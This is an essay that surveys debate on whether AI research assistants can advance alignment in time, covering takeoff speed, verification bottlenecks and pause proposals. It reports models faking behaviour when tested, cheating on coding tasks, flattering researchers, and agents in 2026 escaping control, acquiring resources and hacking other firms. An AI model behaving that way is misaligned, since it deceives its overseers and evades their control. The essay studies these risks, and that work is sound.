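Other sciences correct such errors over time. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea. Alignment researchers may not get that chance, because they could discover their mistake only after a dangerous system has been released.

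Geoffrey Irving, who co-invented AI debate, is one of the paper's four authors. They argue that existing forms of debate don't solve this problem, because these methods break a claim into logical steps and have no good way to combine pieces of uncertain evidence that share flaws. They suggest, among other things, that agents regularly condense a large body of research into a few new experiments. A separate agent would try to predict the original findings from these experiments alone, and its accuracy would show how much information the experiments preserved. People could then read a small set of results closely, though they would have to trust that the set left out nothing important.

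### Why capabilities research may speed up more

Lermen argues that automation will help capabilities research more than alignment research, because capabilities are easier to score. The best models' scores on the programming test SWE-bench Verified rose from about 20 percent in 2024 to over 85 percent by early 2026. Developers have no comparable score for whether a model would deceive them if it had the chance.

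A model might also fake good behaviour if it can recognise a test, whereas it can't fake an ability it doesn't have. Lermen cites a study that asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to tell records of tests from records of real use. Gemini scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Alignment researchers also have to answer questions that capabilities researchers can mostly ignore, such as what an AI should do when the people it works for give it conflicting instructions.

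Carlsmith's partial reply is that poor checking slows capabilities research too. Models cheat on the coding tasks that such research depends on, and they may praise a bad plan when a researcher asks for advice. Companies therefore have strong commercial reasons to solve these problems, and alignment researchers could use the solutions.

AI assistants could speed up capabilities research more than alignment research if a larger share of capabilities research is easy to check. As a rough example, suppose AI makes easily checked work 20 times as fast and doesn't speed up anything else. If 90 percent of capabilities research and 50 percent of alignment research is easy to check, capabilities research becomes 6.9 times as fast and alignment research only 1.9 times. If only 70 percent of capabilities research is easy to check, it becomes 3 times as fast, which makes the gap much smaller, though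 capabilities research still speeds up more. These percentages are assumptions, since nobody has measured the real shares.

Carlsmith himself finds limited comfort in the comparison. A company can repeat a failed training run, but it may not be able to recover from wrongly judging a powerful system to be safe. Companies might also automate capabilities research first and solve the harder checking problems only after their systems have become much more dangerous.

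The experiments suggest that having a good score matters more than whether the research is about alignment or capabilities. Anthropic's agents closed nearly all of the gap on an alignment problem with a clear score, while Sol fell far short of the human method in Epoch AI's capabilities test, which also had a score. The tasks differed too much for a direct comparison, but alignment research isn't always harder to automate. Many alignment experiments also need less computing power, which would be an advantage if a chip shortage held back capabilities research.

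That advantage may shrink as the problems get harder. Chen and colleagues could try hundreds of methods because each took half an hour to train. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and researchers might need many such runs to see one. Chen and colleagues expect that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability. They also point out that agents can't work on a failure in this way until somebody has built a test for it.

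Wen and colleagues likewise expect the main bottleneck to move from having ideas to designing good measures. Models don't yet seem to help much with that, since METR's staff found none of the models' evaluation designs useful.

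## How takeoff speed changes the case for AI assistants

AI assistants can help with alignment only during a limited period. It begins with the first AI that can do useful alignment research. It ends with the first AI that would be disastrous if misaligned, because people may be unable to correct a mistake after that.

The period may already have begun, since Anthropic's agents repaired ten well-defined failures in small models in 2026. Its end is harder to place. MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, an essay that Yudkowsky wrote in 2022, gives examples of AI that would be past it. One is an AI that could get onto the internet without permission and use hacked computers to build something smarter than itself. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded.)

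If Yudkowsky is right that any AI smart enough to help much with alignment is already dangerous, there is no period when AI is useful for alignment but not yet dangerous, and assistants can't contribute much at any takeoff speed. A comment on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* describes the milder problem that developers may find it hard to stop at an AI that can do research alone but isn't yet far more competent than people. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) point out that AI passed through the human range very quickly in Go. AI's research abilities have improved less evenly, so the period could be longer than Go suggests.

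### Labour, time and attention

A faster takeoff doesn't have to mean less AI labour for alignment. Suppose a company needs a million agent-weeks of capabilities research to get from useful assistants to a dangerous system, and it puts a tenth as much, 100,000 agent-weeks, into alignment. If this takes 78 weeks, about 1,280 agents would be working on alignment at any time. If the company runs more agents and gets there in 13 weeks, the number would be about 7,700, but the total alignment work would be the same. This is roughly why *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* argues that alignment research needn't fall behind during recursive self-improvement. The total would fall, though, if the takeoff were fast because capability gains needed less research than expected, or if competition made the company cut alignment's share.

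Trial and correction depend more on calendar time. If it takes six weeks to try a safety method on a new system, watch how the system behaves and fix what went wrong, there is time for 13 rounds in 78 weeks but only two in 13 weeks. AI can shorten the computer work in each round, but some failures appear only in use, and people may be slow to notice or admit them.

OpenAI's incidents in 2026 show how slowly the public can learn what AI agents have done. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) recounts that AI agents started breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July. OpenAI disclosed part of this at the end of July, and outsiders learned only in August that it was much worse than the company had implied. A fair public account therefore came roughly three months after the first escapes, about as long as the whole 13-week takeoff.

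People also have less time to give each decision when everything else speeds up. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought compare a tenfold acceleration of technology to people being awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At ten times the speed, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if the group had needed to decide within 24 hours, it would probably have chosen a quite different and much riskier course.

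Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, separates three things that safe development relies on: progress in safety methods, the ability to evaluate risk, and the ability to hold capabilities back when necessary. AI labour can contribute a great deal to safety methods and something to risk evaluation. Holding capabilities back requires decisions by companies and governments, and having more AI agents in a laboratory doesn't speed those up.

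### Thirty-nine findings or six

Suppose people need two weeks to absorb each important alignment finding and can attend to only one at a time. They could absorb 39 findings in 78 weeks but only 6 in 13 weeks, whether the AI assistants produce fifty or fifty thousand.

People could share the work, but this helps only up to a point:

| How people absorb the findings | In 78 weeks | In 13 weeks |
|---|---|---|
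| One at a time | 39 | 6 |
| One at a time, with tools that halve the time | 78 | 13 |
| Five teams working separately | 195 | 30 |
| Twenty teams, plus one person who spends two working days fitting each finding into the whole | 195 | 32 |
| Any number of teams, if each finding builds on the one before | 39 | 6 |

With twenty teams, the person who combines the findings becomes the bottleneck. A company could divide that job too, but then nobody would understand all the findings. Extra teams don't help at all if each finding makes sense only to someone who has absorbed the previous one.

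People could also accept some findings unread. Suppose a company needs all 39 to decide whether its next system is safe. In 13 weeks, people studying the findings one at a time would absorb 6 and accept the other 33 unread. If each unread finding had a 2 percent chance of containing a serious error, independent of the rest, the chance of at least one such error would be about 49 percent.

This would matter less if most of the findings were unimportant and people knew which ones to read. But if ten of the 39 were crucial and people picked six at random, they would read only one or two of the crucial ones. The assistants could recommend which findings to read, but people would then be trusting those recommendations too.

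The two-week figure is a guess, and nobody has measured how long a typical alignment finding takes to absorb. But the example shows that more research can't make up for a shorter period if people have to understand the research before they use it. If they don't have to, a 13-week takeoff is much less of a problem, as long as the assistants are trustworthy.

### Only one chance

Yudkowsky's main reason for pessimism is that nobody can learn from a mistake that kills everyone. He thinks that with a hundred years and unlimited retries, researchers would learn which ideas for aligning superintelligence work. He also guesses that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing the simple methods that turned out to work, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. On this view, researchers mainly lack survivable failures that would show which methods are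 wrong.

Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn many things from weaker systems, though a fast takeoff would leave little time for that. He regards having a deadline and having only one attempt as two separate difficulties, either of which would be a terrible challenge by historical standards. Slowing down would relax only the deadline, because even a slow takeoff would end with a system whose failure nobody could correct.

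MIRI's essay also argues that weaker systems won't reveal many of the later problems. One example is an AI deliberately behaving better when it is being watched. If this problem is typical in how early it appears, about half of the problems with superintelligence will appear only after AI has started to hide its intentions. Some might appear only when an AI has a real opportunity to overpower its developers, which nobody can safely give it as a test.

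Researchers could try to produce such problems early, in small models. This would be enough only if they could predict every dangerous problem, reproduce it in the right form, and find a solution that still worked on much stronger systems. Yudkowsky doubts that they can. In an August 2026 debate with Geoffrey Irving, he said that aligning superintelligence was beyond current human institutions, according to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026). Irving, who now works on scalable oversight at Resolution, a new organisation, strongly disagreed.

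### Warnings from weaker systems

People who expect a slow takeoff think weaker systems will give both warning and help. In 2022, Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that there is only one critical attempt, but disagreed that earlier experiments would teach people little. He pointed out that researchers can already study deception in small models. If they fail to solve it, they lose regardless of what problems come later. Solving it would expose those later problems, so researchers could work on them too.

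This is a good answer to the claim about hidden problems, but it requires enough time to solve deception first and then deal with the problems it had hidden. If each step took 30 weeks, a 78-week takeoff would leave time for both. In a 13-week takeoff, researchers would still be working on deception when the dangerous system arrived.

Christiano also doubted that alignment would have to survive a sudden leap from weak AI to strong AI. He expected developers to keep training their systems as ability gradually increased, so each correction would only have to carry over to a slightly stronger system. This approach depends on people examining the systems in between. If capability doubled every two weeks and people examined a system every eight weeks, each system they examined would be 16 times as capable as the previous one.

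The record so far supports some of what each of them expected. The 2026 incidents were warnings of the kind Christiano had predicted. Agents cheated, acquired resources and coordinated with one another before any of them could overpower humanity, and researchers now have real cases to study. But the warnings came late. In November 2025, Evan Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) said that most current models seemed pretty well aligned, although he remained very worried about future ones. About eight months later, agents were breaking into other companies' systems. In a takeoff lasting a few months, models could go from seeming aligned to being uncontrollable with no survivable incident in between.

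A warning also has to change what companies do. Christiano thought that having only one attempt at alignment made the problem much harder for institutions but only somewhat harder for science. His reason was that in most fields, companies have to fix a product that doesn't work, but they can sell a very useful AI without having solved alignment.

### Which problems can wait

If later AI will be much better at solving problems, people might reasonably leave many of them until it arrives. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask when this makes sense, assuming that developers do succeed in aligning superintelligence. Their answer depends on whether a problem, or the best opportunity to deal with it, comes before the AI that could help:

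| Problem | Can it wait? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for new drugs by hand | Often | AI could soon make the early work irrelevant |
| Nanotechnology | Mostly | It will probably come late in the explosion |
| People using AI to seize power | No | They could succeed before superintelligence exists, and would then control it |
| Rules for autonomous weapons | No | Countries are setting precedents now |
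| A deal between the US and China to share power and benefits | No | Whoever wins loses the incentive to share |

The last case depends on neither country knowing who will win. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's power and resources to a 20 percent chance of having all of it. Once one of them has superintelligence, it no longer needs the guarantee.

Alignment can't wait for aligned superintelligence, but people can leave a problem to AI research assistants if the assistants will be able to solve it before it becomes dangerous. Aligning an AI far beyond human level may be such a problem. But people can't delegate the question of whether to trust the assistants, because they have to settle it before they rely on the assistants' other answers.

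A fast takeoff increases the number of problems that can't wait. Forethought notes that treaties and new institutions can take years to negotiate, and that superintelligence might not speed this up much. People also need time to learn, so those in charge may never catch up if they don't already know the background when an intelligence explosion starts.

Preparation is therefore worth more if the takeoff is fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest collecting specialised data and writing well-defined questions in advance, so that AI can help with important problems sooner. If this made assistants useful eight weeks earlier, it would lengthen a 13-week period of use by about 60 percent, but a 78-week period by only about 10 percent.

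### Christiano's position in November 2026

Christiano now heads the Alignment Research Center and joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the chance of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), a November 16 interview, Christiano spoke as a private citizen and said the risk over the next year was more like 10 percent than 1 percent. He thought it would be significantly higher than 10 percent if developers went ahead at full speed.

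He gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. By superintelligence he meant AI that is much better than people at almost everything and that people would have very little chance of controlling. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, adds that he sees a 50 percent chance of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as they can. If half of the one-in-three cases ended badly, the risk for the year would be about 17 percent, so the figures are roughly consistent.

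His reasoning starts from the automation of AI research. In September, he thought full automation could easily take anywhere from several months to several years. Within six months of full automation, the resulting feedback loop could produce more algorithmic progress than developers had made since they adopted the Transformer, the basic design of modern language models, nearly a decade earlier. He said the evidence that the loop is strong enough to do this is very uncertain.

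Christiano also thinks the way developers train agents could turn them against human control. Reinforcement learning could produce agents that pursue a high score, or something closely related, and such agents would have a reason to gain power and hide what they have done. Better graders and fixes for cheating should help for the next few generations of models, but he doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

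Combining several approaches might have better odds than using any one alone. Three independent methods that each had a 30 percent chance of working would give about a 66 percent chance that at least one did. But methods that all depend on people recognising bad behaviour would probably fail together. Developers who combined methods also might not be able to tell which one had worked.

The remaining hope is that AI systems will find a solution during the intelligence explosion. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, summarises Christiano as saying that things will probably end badly unless the systems think of something that people haven't. Assistants are therefore essential, but they would have to make their most important discovery when people are least able to check it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, complains that AI companies have no real plan beyond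 hoping that people and wiser AIs will work something out together. He considers every alternative he knows of at least as bad, except not building superintelligence.

Christiano wants the companies to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft, because a company may discover halfway through an intelligence explosion that it needs to slow down. If China could steal the model or the methods behind it, slowing down would not stop others from continuing, and the company would be under great pressure to continue too. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano would continue the pause until alignment was ready as well.

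An early pause would also give assistants more time to help. In the invented example, 26 extra weeks before a 13-week takeoff would let people absorb 19 findings instead of 6. Since the pause would apply to algorithms, existing assistants could keep working throughout it.

### What changed in his view

Some of this is hard to reconcile with what Christiano wrote ten years earlier. In a 2016 essay, reprinted in *Prosaic AI alignment* (Morgan S, 2026), he argued that people might build human-level AI without learning anything that made alignment easier, so he rejected the attitude that "we'll know how to cross that bridge when we come to it". The best plan available in 2026 is fairly close to that attitude. He doesn't recommend relying on it, which is partly why he wants a pause.

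In 2022, Christiano thought that no current plan was particularly likely to work without a lot of trial and correction. He expected the transition to take years, with a real chance that it would take only months. His view of alignment has therefore changed less than his view of the time available. Mowshowitz says that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016. But the shorter timeline matters a lot, because a plan that needs many rounds of correction may be reasonable if there are five years to carry it out but hopeless if there is only one.

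### Arguments against pausing first

Some people think the danger is further away. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at 20 percent, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50 percent. The episode also includes the objection that if AI development paused now, people still wouldn't understand what was at stake. The pause might then collapse, or use up political support that would be more useful later, when assistants were better and the danger was clearer.

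That is a serious objection if people can choose when to pause. Christiano worries that they may not be able to, because poor security could make a later pause useless. Even Erdil's 20 percent estimate is high enough to justify starting on security now. Erdil and Kokotajlo agree that the world needs a plan in either case.

Another objection is that AI development might never restart after a pause. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that AI progress depends on a rush of investment, which a pause would probably end, leaving only the slow improvement of computer chips. It also argues that never building superintelligence would be worse than accepting a moderate risk. KatjaGrace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks people are unlikely to abandon something so valuable for an extremely long time. She compares the worry to refusing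 to let anyone put out a fire on your clothes in case you never get warm again. A pause could well cause an investment crash, but investors have returned to AI after earlier slumps, and a decade's delay is easier to recover from than a takeoff that goes badly.

Amodei prefers to slow capabilities down without stopping them. This avoids some of the drawbacks of a pause, but it works only if alignment needs no more than a modest amount of extra time. Lifland expects alignment to need many years, even with AI help. Rodriguez and Cox report a similar view from Kokotajlo, who thinks people could probably solve alignment, but not in three months and probably not in time.

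Kokotajlo's preferred scenario, Plan A, includes a long pause in the mid-2030s, when AI is better than top human experts but not yet far beyond them. The number of AI workers would keep doubling once or twice a year during the pause, which could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved. In the invented example, a five-year pause would give people time to absorb 130 findings, with much better assistants than those of 2026. But countries would have to agree to stop just when their AI was most useful for building something stronger, and to recognise that point before passing it.
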